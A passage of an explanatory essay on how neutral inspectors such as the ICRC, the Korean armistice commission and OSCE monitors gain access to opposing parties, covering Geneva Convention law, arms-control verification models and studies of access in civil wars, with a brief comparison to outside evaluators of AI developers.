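# How a neutral intermediary gains inspection access to opposing parties, from the Red Cross to AI safety audits

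## What neutral inspection is and what the law of war provides

In a neutral inspection, an outsider who takes no side in a conflict examines something that one party holds and its opponent cannot see. Most of the experience with it comes from war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation founded in Geneva in 1863, has visited captured soldiers for more than a century. Weapons inspectors have been examining laboratories and military sites for less time, and in the last few years rival AI companies have let outsiders examine models and safety records that they keep from one another. In each setting, someone has to decide whether to let the outsider in and on what terms.

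An officer at a prison camp guards captured enemy soldiers while their army is still fighting his own. An ICRC field representative, called a delegate, arrives with a doctor or a nurse and asks to come in. She wants to see the dormitories, kitchen, latrines and punishment cells, talk to prisoners without a guard present, write down names, and come back another day. The officer may have something to be ashamed of. Even if he doesn't, he would be showing a stranger how his camp works while her colleagues visit camps on the other side of the front.

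Inspection access is permission to enter, look, question people and return, which is stronger than just receiving information. The *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949), known as the Third Geneva Convention, requires each side in a war to run an information bureau that passes on the names of the prisoners it holds and news of their transfers, escapes, illnesses and deaths. All of this information comes from the captor, and a visit lets someone else check it. *Deprived of Freedom* (2002), an ICRC leaflet on its work in prisons, describes how the organisation compares what the authorities tell it with the lists its own delegates draw up and with the accounts of people who saw an arrest.

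### Neutral, impartial, independent

Neutrality, impartiality and independence are often confused. Neutrality means that the intermediary takes no side in the fighting or in the political quarrel behind it. Impartiality means that it decides whom to help first by need alone, whatever their nationality, faith or politics. Independence means that no government or donor directs what it does.

An organisation can be neutral, independent or impartial without being all three. A neutral state's diplomats may take no side in a war but still follow orders from their foreign ministry. Even if a national Red Cross society treats every patient alike, the enemy may see it as part of its government. In *Protecting people deprived of their liberty* (2016), its policy text on detention, the ICRC gives "acceptance, perception, neutrality and independence" as the reasons national societies usually stay out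 of prisons in wartime. Impartiality also widens the ICRC's own task. Where captured fighters share a building with ordinary convicts, its delegates look at everyone's living conditions, because the convicts may need as much help as the fighters, or more.

An inspecting intermediary examines conditions rather than trying to bring the parties to an agreement, which is a mediator's job. When prisoners go on hunger strike, ICRC delegates check whether the strikers receive proper care and whether anyone is forcing them to eat, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on detention. They do not judge the protest or mediate between the strikers and the authorities. The two roles overlap more when enemies agree to release prisoners. The ICRC may then help the two sides talk about humanitarian matters and arrange safe passage, but it does not decide who is released.

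The ICRC does not act as a judge either, and its delegates do not comment on why the authorities detained someone. They look only at how prisoners live and how guards and interrogators treat them, though they do check that anyone facing trial has the minimum legal safeguards. Unlike a regulator, the ICRC can recommend a change but cannot order one or punish a refusal.

### From permission to treaty

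The ICRC dates its work for prisoners to 1870, but its delegates did not start visiting prisoners of war until the First World War. By its own description, the ICRC in 1914 was a local philanthropic society with fewer than a dozen members and little money. No treaty gave it a role in the camps. According to its overview of those years, it relied on two texts, both rather thin. The 1907 Hague Convention's rules on prisoners touched on camp visits, and a 1912 resolution of a Red Cross conference in Washington entrusted the ICRC with distributing relief to captured servicemen.

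The ICRC therefore lobbied the countries at war intensively, first of all for permission to visit prisoners, according to *International Committee of the Red Cross*, an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Belligerents began to grant permission in December 1914, and all the main ones eventually agreed. The first inspections took place in Germany, the United Kingdom and France in January 1915. By 1923, when the last prisoners were freed, 41 delegates had visited 524 camps in Europe, Africa and Asia. They checked the same things each time (food, hygiene and quarters) and wrote a report. One copy went to the captor, so that it could fix any problems, and another to the prisoners' own government. The ICRC also published and sold the reports, a practice it later gave up.

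Neutral states also sent visitors to the camps. Under an older diplomatic custom, a state at war could ask a neutral state, called a protecting power, to look after its interests and its nationals in the enemy's hands. The ICRC lists Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the Holy See and, until 1917, the United States among those that reported on camps during the war. One weakness of this arrangement is that a neutral state can join the fighting, as the United States did in 1917. Another is that protecting powers act for particular states. The ICRC was the only organisation to visit the camps of all the warring states and apply the same criteria throughout, so a government could compare the report on its own camps with the report on the enemy's.

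States wrote visits to prisoners of war into a treaty in 1929, but they gave the right of entry to the protecting powers. A protecting power's representatives could enter any place where a belligerent interned prisoners of war and talk to the prisoners, "as a general rule without witnesses". The treaty only left the ICRC free to do humanitarian work with the belligerents' consent. Its delegates therefore had no legal right to enter the camps in the Second World War, much as in the First.

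They made over 11,170 visits during that war to camps for prisoners of war and interned civilians, according to the ICRC's leaflet. A delegate may have visited the same camp many times. The count also covers only states that were party to the 1929 treaty, so it doesn't show what share of the war's prisoners ever saw a delegate.

### The right of entry since 1949

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 turned the guest into a visitor with a right. In the ICRC's *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), its lawyers describe Article 126 as recognising a supervisory role that the organisation had already been playing on its own initiative. Practice came first, and the states then wrote it down. Article 126 of the Third Convention covers prisoners of war, and it first sets out what the representatives of a protecting power may do:

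- They may go to all places where prisoners of war may be, in particular places of internment, imprisonment and labour, and enter all premises that prisoners occupy. They may also go to the places that prisoners leave, pass through and reach during a transfer.
- They may interview prisoners without witnesses, in person or through an interpreter.
- They choose which places to visit. The captor may not limit how long the visits last or how often they happen.
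- The captor may prohibit visits only for reasons of "imperative military necessity", and then only as "an exceptional and temporary measure".

One more sentence gives ICRC delegates "the same prerogatives". It is easy to pass over, and it is the whole difference from 1929.

The wording still leaves the captor some room. The article doesn't say who decides whether a military necessity is real, so the government that runs the camp judges first. The ICRC must also submit the appointment of its delegates to that government for approval. The government can therefore reject a particular person while accepting the institution, and it can delay a team through slow or fussy approval without refusing a visit. However, Article 6 of the same Convention forbids belligerents to make special agreements that leave prisoners worse off, which seems to rule out a private bargain to keep delegates away. Other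 relief societies have a weaker position under Article 125. The captor may limit their number and restrict them for its own security, but it must respect the ICRC's "special position" at all times.

Article 143 of the *Convention (IV) Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), the Fourth Geneva Convention, repeats the main terms almost word for word for civilians in enemy hands: access to all places of internment, detention and work, interviews without witnesses, free choice of places, no limit on the length or frequency of visits, and the same narrow exception. Delegates again need approval, here from the power that governs the territory where they will work. Article 125 of the same convention bars a camp commander from denying an internee these visits as a disciplinary punishment.

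Article 143 lets a government temporarily close a place to visits, but the Fourth Convention has a second exception, Article 5, which applies to individuals. In occupied territory, the occupier may treat someone detained as a spy or saboteur, or on definite suspicion of activity hostile to its security, as having forfeited "rights of communication" where "absolute military security so requires". The detainee keeps the right to humane treatment and a fair trial, and must get the other rights back as soon as security allows. The article does not define communication, so an occupier can argue that a spy should not talk privately with a delegate. The ICRC can answer that visits matter most when detention is secret. Prisoners of war face no equivalent clause.

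The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 kept the role of the protecting powers, at least on paper. Article 8 requires states to apply the whole treaty "under the scrutiny of the Protecting Powers". Under Article 11, these neutral states also act as mediators, offering their good offices when the belligerents disagree about the treaty. If prisoners have no protecting power, Article 10 requires the captor to ask a neutral state, or an organisation that offers "all guarantees of impartiality and efficacy", to take over the functions. If that fails, the captor must ask for or accept the services of a humanitarian organisation, such as the ICRC, to carry out the humanitarian functions. The ICRC's access under Article 126 does not depend on these arrangements, so its delegates may visit whether or not the prisoners have a protecting power.

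### Civil wars

Everything so far applies to wars between states. For civil wars, the four Conventions share a single article, common Article 3, under which an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC "may offer its services to the Parties ...". The offer is lawful, so a government cannot treat it as an unfriendly act, but neither the government nor the rebels have to accept it. The parties should also try to bring other parts of the Conventions into force by special agreement, possibly including those on access to prisoners, but this too requires their consent.

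A government fighting rebels may fear that admitting the ICRC would treat them as a lawful enemy. The drafters expected some governments to refuse for this reason, so common Article 3 ends with the rule that applying it does not affect the legal status of the parties. The ICRC repeats the point in *Protecting people deprived of their liberty*, which says that accepting its visits does not amount to admitting that an armed conflict exists and gives the prisoners no special status. The ICRC says it has offered and carried out such visits for decades, and that they have become widely accepted. The permission can be a signed agreement, an exchange of letters, an order to the prisons, or a spoken promise. In unrest that falls short of civil war, common Article 3 does not apply, and the ICRC relies on the statutes of the Red Cross movement for its right to offer visits.

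### A right still needs someone to open the door

The law on access to detainees in a war between states is among the firmest in international law. The Commentary treats the ICRC's right to visit everyone detained in connection with such a war as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed. Yet in 2022, nearly eight months into the full-scale war between Russia and Ukraine, the ICRC said it still did not have unimpeded and repeated access to all prisoners of war, despite persistent requests to visit every place of detention. Some people blamed the ICRC, which replied that the states and the detaining authorities were the ones who could change the situation.

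Refusing the ICRC access to detainees is unlawful. *Opinion on ICRC Access to All Places of Detention* (2024), from Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a legal programme, argues this about Palestinians whom Israel detained from Gaza and the West Bank, and adds that a refusal raises serious concern about ill-treatment. But the Conventions provide few ways to compel access. Under Article 132 of the Third Convention, a party to the conflict may request an enquiry into an alleged violation, and the parties themselves decide how it is conducted. States must search for and prosecute people who commit "grave breaches", which Article 130 lists as wilful killing, torture and inhuman treatment, forcing a prisoner to serve in the enemy's army, denying a fair trial, and a few others. Denying access to a delegate is not on the list. It breaks the treaty, and states have a general duty to suppress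 such acts, but an officer who turns the ICRC away need not expect a foreign court to pursue him for it. A government that refuses access mainly risks political consequences and worse treatment of its own captured soldiers.

An AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, and an evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses those models or the developer's safety practices. Just as a delegate asks to see the dormitories and punishment cells, an evaluator asks for the models (including unreleased ones), the records of how the company trained and tested them, and time with the staff, who know what the records leave out. A competitor would like to see much of this material too. No treaty gives an evaluator a right of entry comparable to the one in Article 126.

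## What makes an intermediary acceptable to both sides

Most outsiders have no treaty right of entry and get in because each party would rather admit them than keep them out. People usually attribute this to the outsiders' neutrality, a word they use for three different things.

An intermediary is neutral if it would reach the same findings from the same evidence whichever party it was inspecting, and it is perceived as neutral if each party believes this. A scrupulous Swiss doctor may be neutral and still look like a Western agent to the guard who checks her papers. A body is balanced if each side has named the same number of its members, so a commission of two partisans from each camp is balanced although nobody on it is neutral. Enemies who cannot agree that anyone is neutral tend to settle for balance, because they can check it by counting members.

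### The argument from neutrality to access

The argument that neutrality produces access has four premises:

1. The intermediary has no stake in the outcome, so it has no reason to distort what it finds.
2. It does not help the enemy. What it sees in a camp does not reach the other army.
3. It treats both parties the same, with the same questions and the same standards.
4. It is useful to both. Each party gets something from it, such as news of its own captured soldiers.

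If all four hold, a party risks little by letting the intermediary in and gains something in return.

The ICRC tells authorities about abuses that its delegates hear of and urges them to investigate, but it won't supply evidence for a prosecution. If a court convicts a returned foreign fighter using ICRC material, the armed group he fought for abroad may stop talking to the ICRC and close its prisons to delegates.

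The argument has two gaps. One is that a party acts on what it believes, so the first three premises have to look true as well as be true. Iraq, for example, accused United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s of spying for its enemies. The more serious gap is that the first three premises protect a party only from an unfair report. A government that tortures prisoners or smuggles aircraft into the country may fear an honest inspector more than a biased one, whose findings it could dismiss. For that government, acceptance depends on the fourth premise, and the benefit has to outweigh the harm of being found out.

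### Korea: a balanced commission

The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice between the United Nations Command, led by the United States, and the North Korean and Chinese armies. Both sides promised not to build up their forces. They could replace soldiers one for one and worn-out weapons with similar ones, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they did no more than that. The armistice text, in the World and Japan Database's *Agreement ... concerning a military armistice in Korea* (1953), defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which met the definition despite being Soviet satellites.

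The drafters required each of the twenty inspection teams to draw half its officers from each pair of countries, and even a sub-team of two had to have one from each. Ten teams were stationed at fixed ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, while the other ten were available to investigate complaints. The Commission itself had four members, with nobody to break a tie.

In 1954, Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, described to Parliament three ways of obstructing the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea (Hansard). A two-to-two vote kept an inspection team from setting out. If a team did set out, the North Koreans could refuse it proper facilities. If it saw something anyway, the Polish and Czechoslovak members could block an agreed report. Britain had fought on the southern side, so this is one party's account, but *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson,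 2006) describes much the same pattern using Swedish and Swiss sources.

In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to inspect Uiju airfield, because it believed North Korea had brought in crated fighter aircraft after the armistice. The Commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the inspection team. When the inspectors reached the airfield they found no crates, though according to Lloyd they saw many new combat aircraft. The North Koreans said the planes had been there since before the armistice. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the planes had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the Commission sent no report.

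The inspectors learned little more from routine checks. At the northern railway station of Manpo, they could examine trains only after giving two hours' notice. They checked about four a week against the North Koreans' own declarations, without seeing original documents, and the contents always matched exactly. At Sinuiju, Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, found many boxes of apples. He thought real control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. By the end of February 1954, the northern side had reported no combat aircraft entering or leaving, while the United Nations Command had reported 2,434 entering and 2,838 leaving, according to Lloyd's figures.

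Four Swiss members could have sent teams without a two-two deadlock and reported what they saw at Uiju, but they could not have made the base commander hand over his log. The North seems to have cooperated poorly with the Commission even though it had nominated half the members. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* refers to internal reports of false information and insufficient help from the North Koreans. The Commission's balanced membership therefore explains its internal deadlock better than it explains the inspectors' lack of access.

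The South had its own reasons for wanting the inspectors gone. Its government never accepted the Commission as neutral, and in April 1954 the inspectors there also lost access to original documents. Around New Year 1955, the South Korean police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety. The Americans suspected both delegations of espionage and wanted to modernise their own forces. In January 1955 the head of the United Nations Command proposed abolishing the Commission because it obstructed his military activities.

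On 31 May 1956 the Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the Command's legal argument that this was a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had failed to keep. According to a June 1956 press report in Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*, the northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if inspectors could still visit the South occasionally, but the Command refused. Jonsson counts the suspension as a violation because the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. On 9 June the Commission ordered its remaining teams back from the ports in both North and South. A year later the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons.

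Both sides then grew fonder of the Commission. South Korean officers began to praise the Swedes and Swiss once the Commission could no longer obstruct rearmament, and both armies thought neutral officers on the border made a new war less likely. An intermediary can evidently become more acceptable by inspecting less. The North tolerated its own nominees only while they were allies. It dismissed the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, after communism fell and Czechoslovakia split, and forced the Poles out in 1995.

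Korea supports the first premise, since members with a stake in the outcome undermined the Commission's votes and reports. But Sweden and Switzerland had much less of a stake, and they couldn't see the North's records either. The inspections also had to be useful to both sides, and they weren't. Inspection helps a party that is keeping its promises and wants to check on its enemy, but it offers very little to one that is breaking them. By 1955 the southern side also wanted to be free of the limits that the inspectors were checking.

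### Ukraine: consent in Vienna, refusal at the checkpoint

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, relied instead on the consent of its members, which include both Russia and Ukraine. They agreed by consensus in March 2014 to send civilian monitors to Ukraine. The mandate provided for 100 monitors at first and up to 400 more, with "safe and secure access throughout Ukraine". The monitors watched the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons in the east, where armed groups backed by Russia held part of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions.

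A government's vote in Vienna did not settle what a man with a rifle would do at a checkpoint near Donetsk. The mission kept count of such encounters, and the OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) gives the figures for 2020:

| Eastern Ukraine, 2020 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 6,926 | 5,112 |
| Patrols restricted | 659 (about 10%) | 193 (about 4%) |
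| Visits to the Luhansk border area | 102 | 55 |
| Border visits restricted | 51 (50%) | 32 (58%) |

A restriction could be a refusal, a long delay, a condition such as an escort, or interference with the mission's equipment. In the second half of the year, 93 per cent of restrictions happened outside government-controlled territory. The OSCE warned against reading the fall from 10 to 4 per cent as progress. During the pandemic the mission sent out fewer patrols and went less often to places where it had usually been turned away. One checkpoint that had accounted for 108 restrictions in the first half of the year was closed in the second.

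The averages also don't show where the refusals happened, so a mission that can make 96 per cent of its patrols freely may still miss what a party wants to hide. In the south of the Donetsk region, about 61 per cent of patrols in areas outside government control met a restriction. Near the Russian border in Luhansk, guards refused access on more than half of the visits, although monitors needed to see the border to know whether men and weapons were crossing it. Guards cited demining, exercises or orders from superiors.

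Drones did not solve the problem. In those six months, 98 of 141 long-range flights met signal interference that the mission attributed to jamming or probable jamming, and it could not tell which side was responsible. Its drones came under gunfire nine times in government-controlled areas and eight times outside them.

The OSCE counted 851 restrictions in 2021, according to figures relayed by UATV (2022), a Ukrainian broadcaster. That was about as many as in the whole of 2020. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that in November 2021 the OSCE's leaders complained of new obstacles in Luhansk that were "effectively preventing" the mission's operations.

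The mission needed every OSCE state's consent to begin and to continue. This requirement gave it legitimacy but also let any one state end it. Its mandate came up for renewal on 31 March 2022, five weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine and most other states wanted to extend it, according to Norway's *On the extension of the mandate of the Special Monitoring Mission* (2022), but Russia would not agree. Four weeks later, the OSCE (2022) announced the mission's closure, saying that Russia's position had left it no choice.

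In November 2026 Russia was still holding three Ukrainians who had worked for the OSCE mission, Vadym Golda, Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov. A Russian-installed court had sentenced Golda to 14 years for espionage, according to The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE staff members*. Prosecutors claimed he had collected information on industrial sites for a foreign intelligence service and that missiles later hit those sites. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia's unlawful detention of former OSCE officials* (2026) contains a joint statement in which France, Germany and Britain called the detentions unlawful and pointed out that Russia had agreed to the mission.

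Whether or not the charge is true, it shows how easily a monitor can be challenged on the second premise, because a monitor's job is to record what is located where, as a spy would. The mission's public reports raised a similar problem. If one side imposes 93 per cent of the restrictions, an accurate count will look like an accusation against that side, even if the monitors treat everyone equally.

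### Charges of bias against the ICRC

The ICRC depends more than the other two bodies on how the parties perceive it, because it is neither balanced nor answerable to a council of states. Since 2022, officials on two sides of two wars have publicly attacked it.

In March 2022 the ICRC was planning an office in Rostov-on-Don, a Russian city near the Ukrainian border. Mykhailo Radutskyi, who chaired the health committee of Ukraine's parliament, objected that the office would legitimize Russia's removal of Ukrainian civilians. The ICRC denied any part in forced evacuations. That October, President Volodymyr Zelensky accused it of inaction over the prison at Olenivka, in occupied Donetsk, where an explosion had killed dozens of Ukrainian prisoners of war. The ICRC said the responsibility lay with the states holding the prisoners. In late 2023 Eli Cohen, Israel's foreign minister, said the Red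 Cross had no right to exist if it could not visit the hostages Hamas was holding in Gaza. The ICRC replied that it could not force its way in and needed their captors' agreement.

Only the complaint about Rostov directly accuses the ICRC of taking sides, since it alleges help to the enemy. The other two are mainly about failure, and a party's refusal of a request does not show that the ICRC favours that party. To judge whether the ICRC is biased, a critic would need to know whether it presses each party equally hard. Critics usually can't tell, because the ICRC does most of this in private. The discretion that reassures a captor can therefore make the prisoner's own government suspicious, and the ICRC may also need access to prisoners whom that government holds.

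Officials also have an incentive to accuse the ICRC of bias. A government under pressure from prisoners' families can direct some of their anger at the ICRC, which is easier to reach than a prison run by the enemy. The complaints may still be sincere, and the ICRC may still have performed badly, but a public accusation of bias is weak evidence that a government no longer finds the intermediary useful.

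### Neutrality between an aggressor and a victim

Some critics object to neutrality itself. They argue that when one state invades another, treating the two alike ignores the most important fact about the war and helps the stronger or more ruthless side. In their view, confidentiality adds to the unfairness, because silence about abuses most benefits the side that commits more of them.

The first half of the ICRC's answer to the complaint about symmetry is legal. The law of war applies equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting, and the preamble to the 1977 protocol that supplements the Geneva Conventions says so expressly. A captured conscript from the invading army has the same claim to food and decent treatment as a captured defender. This is a good answer because ICRC delegates can treat prisoners alike without implying that the two governments are equally in the right.

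The practical argument for neutrality is that it helps the victim of aggression more than taking the victim's side would. The ICRC describes its aim as "rectification rather than retribution", meaning that it tries to stop ongoing abuses and leaves punishment to others. If it condemned the aggressor or gave courts evidence against it, the ICRC could lose access to the people the aggressor holds, who are mostly the victim's own soldiers and civilians.

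That is a claim about consequences, which the ICRC concedes are hard to measure because they may come much later or in another country. It presumes, without offering figures, that disclosing its information usually does more harm than good. The presumption is reasonable where delegates are getting into the camps, since they could lose that access. It is much weaker where the aggressor keeps them out anyway. Those prisoners have then gained nothing from the ICRC's silence, and the case for it rests on visits the ICRC hopes to make later or in another war.

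## Why a party agrees to be inspected

A government or rebel group that lets an inspector in takes a risk and expects something in return. One can write its choice as a rough sum. The party agrees when

b + r > p·s + e

Here b is what the party gains from access, such as news of its own captured soldiers or medicine for its prisons, and r is the harm it risks by refusing. The enemy may close its own camps to inspectors in reply, a donor may cut aid, or onlookers may assume the party has something to hide. On the right, p is the chance that secrets leak through the inspection, and s is the damage if they do. The last term, e, is the harm to the party from having its conduct exposed, which is much greater for an army that beats its prisoners than for one that doesn't.

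The numbers in this table are only an illustration:

| Terms of the inspection | b + r | p·s + e | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report, 20% chance of a leak | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.2 × 20 + 2 = 6 | Refuses |
| Private report, 10% chance of a leak | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.1 × 20 + 2 = 4 | Agrees |
| Public report, 10% chance of a leak | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.1 × 20 + 4 = 6 | Refuses |

The party agrees to inspection if the chance of a leak is halved, but refuses again if the report is public, because publication raises e from 2 to 4. It would accept any leak risk below 15 per cent with a private report, but only a risk below 5 per cent with a public one. An inspector who publishes therefore has to be about three times as good at keeping secrets.

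Nobody can measure these quantities, and anyone free to choose the numbers could make them fit any decision afterwards. The sum is more useful for working out the likely effect of a change in the terms. It also helps distinguish between reasons for refusal. A government may keep inspectors out because it tortures prisoners, or because it treats them well but keeps missiles at the same site, so a refusal alone does not prove abuse.

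### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an enemy

This calculation covers only the party being inspected. Its rival must also find the inspection worthwhile, and the restrictions that make an inspection safe for the host can make it useless to the rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start by asking why two rivals continue an arms race when both could stop, keep the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but inspectors could remove that fear if they were allowed to look everywhere.

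In the model, one state can arm in secret while its rival watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability q. Success is obvious to everyone, and the rival has a chance t of detecting an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. The rival offers concessions worth up to R in return for compliance and withdraws them when cheating comes to light. Let G be what the cheat gains from being armed, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to later payoffs, and changing their letters, the state keeps its promise when

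[q + t(1 − q)] × R ≥ q × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheat would expect to lose, and the right side is what it would expect to gain. Suppose, again for illustration, that R = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival must be able to detect at least a third of the attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect at least seven in eight. A state that can build a weapon quickly therefore needs much closer inspection than one that can't. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

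There is also a maximum level of inspection that a host will accept, which they call the security requirement. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it or how weak its garrison is. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The host foresees this and won't open up that far. If the rival needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but inspections that give it 50 per cent already reveal too much, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

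The model predicts that the two states would always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing of military value beyond whether the host was cheating. This holds however tempting it is to cheat, and even if inspections sometimes miss cheating, so distrust alone doesn't prevent a deal. Much depends on what else inspectors would see at the site. Plants that make nuclear material are few, large and often civilian. But a state can turn that material into a weapon at any of many military bases and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives, so a rival that wanted to check would have to search the bases.

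### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three sets of negotiations. Their account of the Iraqi case relies heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

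Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq probably refused more to protect other secrets (p·s) than to hide weapons (e). It did, however, plan to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the naval limits without inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have been harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted them because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" in 1933. Britain worried about France finding out as well as Germany, because it had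 promised to help France against a German attack and the French might stop believing the promise.

The Cold War allows a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over the same weapons. Satellites could easily miss the mobile launchers that carried intermediate-range missiles, so an agreement needed inspectors on the ground. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and the Americans later concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the 1985 to 1987 talks, the United States proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two states signed a treaty, although both knew some cheating might escape notice.

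The comparison is useful because the weapons and the rivals stayed the same while the inspections changed. However, the Soviet leadership changed too, and Mikhail Gorbachev might have wanted an agreement enough to accept more risk. Coe and Vaynman also rely partly on what officials said during negotiations to judge how severe each side thought the trade-off was, and an official who dislikes a treaty can always cite security. The arms races they examined account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

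The model also assumes that both states would want a deal if they could check compliance. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) places the question of why adversaries negotiate at all ahead of the technical problem of checking compliance. A government that expects to win an arms race may not care how well designed the inspections are.

One way around the trade-off is a neutral intermediary that inspects everything and tells the rival only whether the host is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman write that in principle this removes the problem altogether, because the rival learns only whether it is safe. In practice, the host must believe that the inspectors won't pass on more, and the rival must believe that they will report any cheating they find. The CIA's use of the teams in Iraq gives hosts reason to doubt the inspectors. In the sum, neutrality mainly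 reduces p, but only if the intermediary can keep spies out of its staff.

### Who lets the ICRC into prisons in civil wars

A prison usually contains fewer military secrets than a missile factory, so p·s should matter less, and e more, to a government considering a visit from the ICRC. In *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, Jo and Thomson (2013) examined which governments and rebel groups accepted visits to detainees in civil conflicts between 1991 and 2006. They argued that both admit the ICRC when they want others to regard them as legitimate. In the sum, a reputation for decent behaviour is part of b, and losing it is part of r.

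The study covered 103 conflicts, 35 of them in democracies, from a Scandinavian database that counts a conflict when fighting between a government and an organised armed group causes at least 25 battle deaths. It excluded wars between states, where the law already gives the ICRC a right of entry, but included civil conflicts in which a foreign state had intervened. Because the ICRC rarely names the rebel group it is dealing with, the study usually treated rebels with shared aims in the same country as one party. Separating the groups changed the results little.

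Jo and Thomson read the ICRC's annual reports to find out who had granted access. For example, they coded Tajikistan's government as allowing no visits in 1998. That year's report described numerous contacts at the highest levels, but the government refused because its law banned outside contact for detainees under investigation. The researchers then used an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, to see which characteristics went with more access.

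Democracies and governments that depended on foreign aid were more likely to let the ICRC visit prisoners. Governments facing militarily strong rebels also seem to have been more willing, perhaps because strong rebels have the organisation to negotiate and win recognition. Allowing visits is a separate decision from attacking villages, so this is consistent with other researchers' finding that governments under threat kill more civilians.

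Rebel groups were more likely to grant access if they had a legal political wing, relied on support from the local population, controlled territory, or received support from abroad. A group with a political wing has voters to consider and perhaps a future in parliament. It also has politicians whom an intermediary can contact, so the link between political wings and access may partly reflect how easy these groups are to negotiate with rather than how much they care about their image.

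Rebel groups do not seem to become more open to inspection as they age. The FARC and the ELN, two guerrilla movements that had fought the Colombian government since the 1960s, allowed the ICRC to see detainees only once in the sixteen years studied. Sendero Luminoso, the Maoist insurgency in Peru, never did during its years in the sample.

Jo and Thomson found little evidence of reciprocity, in which one side grants access because the other does. They checked whether one side's decision was linked to the other's earlier decision, and then whether both sides granted access at the same time. They call this a very rough test, because it is hard to tell whether two armies are reacting to each other or to the same ceasefire. The result fits earlier research by the political scientist James Morrow, who found weaker evidence of reciprocity in the treatment of prisoners of war than in areas such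 as aerial bombing. A party may still fear retaliation, but that fear seems to explain less about why it grants access than one might expect.

### What the annual reports leave out

The study's main weakness is that Jo and Thomson counted a case as one without visits when an annual report did not give the information. A rebel group might be missing from a report because it turned the ICRC down, because delegates never managed to contact it, or because it held no prisoners. The ICRC also negotiates confidentially, so it may leave a refusal out of the report while talks continue. Those talks usually take a year or two, and a short conflict can end before they produce a result.

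Strong rebel groups were much more likely to have usable records than weak ones. If weak groups are harder to find, counting their missing records as refusals makes strong groups look more willing by comparison. Jo and Thomson tried to account for this by controlling for mountainous terrain and the intensity of the fighting, which make groups harder to reach.

Jo and Thomson also repeated the analysis using only cases without missing information. Having a legal political wing was still consistently associated with access, but the evidence for territorial control became weak and the link with foreign support disappeared. They prefer their original results because excluding cases with missing information ignores why it is missing. This is reasonable, but the finding about political wings is clearly the firmest of the three. Several of the characteristics also occur together, so it is difficult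 to say which one matters.

*Compliant Rebels* (Jo, 2015) applies the argument about legitimacy to detention, the killing of civilians and the use of child soldiers. Jo and Bryant (2013) found that rebels with a centralised administration were more likely to admit the ICRC and that brutal groups were less likely to, possibly because they feared prosecution. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2024* (Bamber-Zryd, 2024) puts the number of armed groups at more than 450.

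### A later study of governments

Futsuki and Sekiyama (2022), in *Success Factors for Humanitarian Access*, used the same annual reports but looked only at governments, including those at peace. They objected to treating no mention of access as a refusal, because a peaceful country may have no detainees of the kind the ICRC wants to visit. When a report didn't mention access, they used the country's last known answer for up to a few years and then excluded the country.

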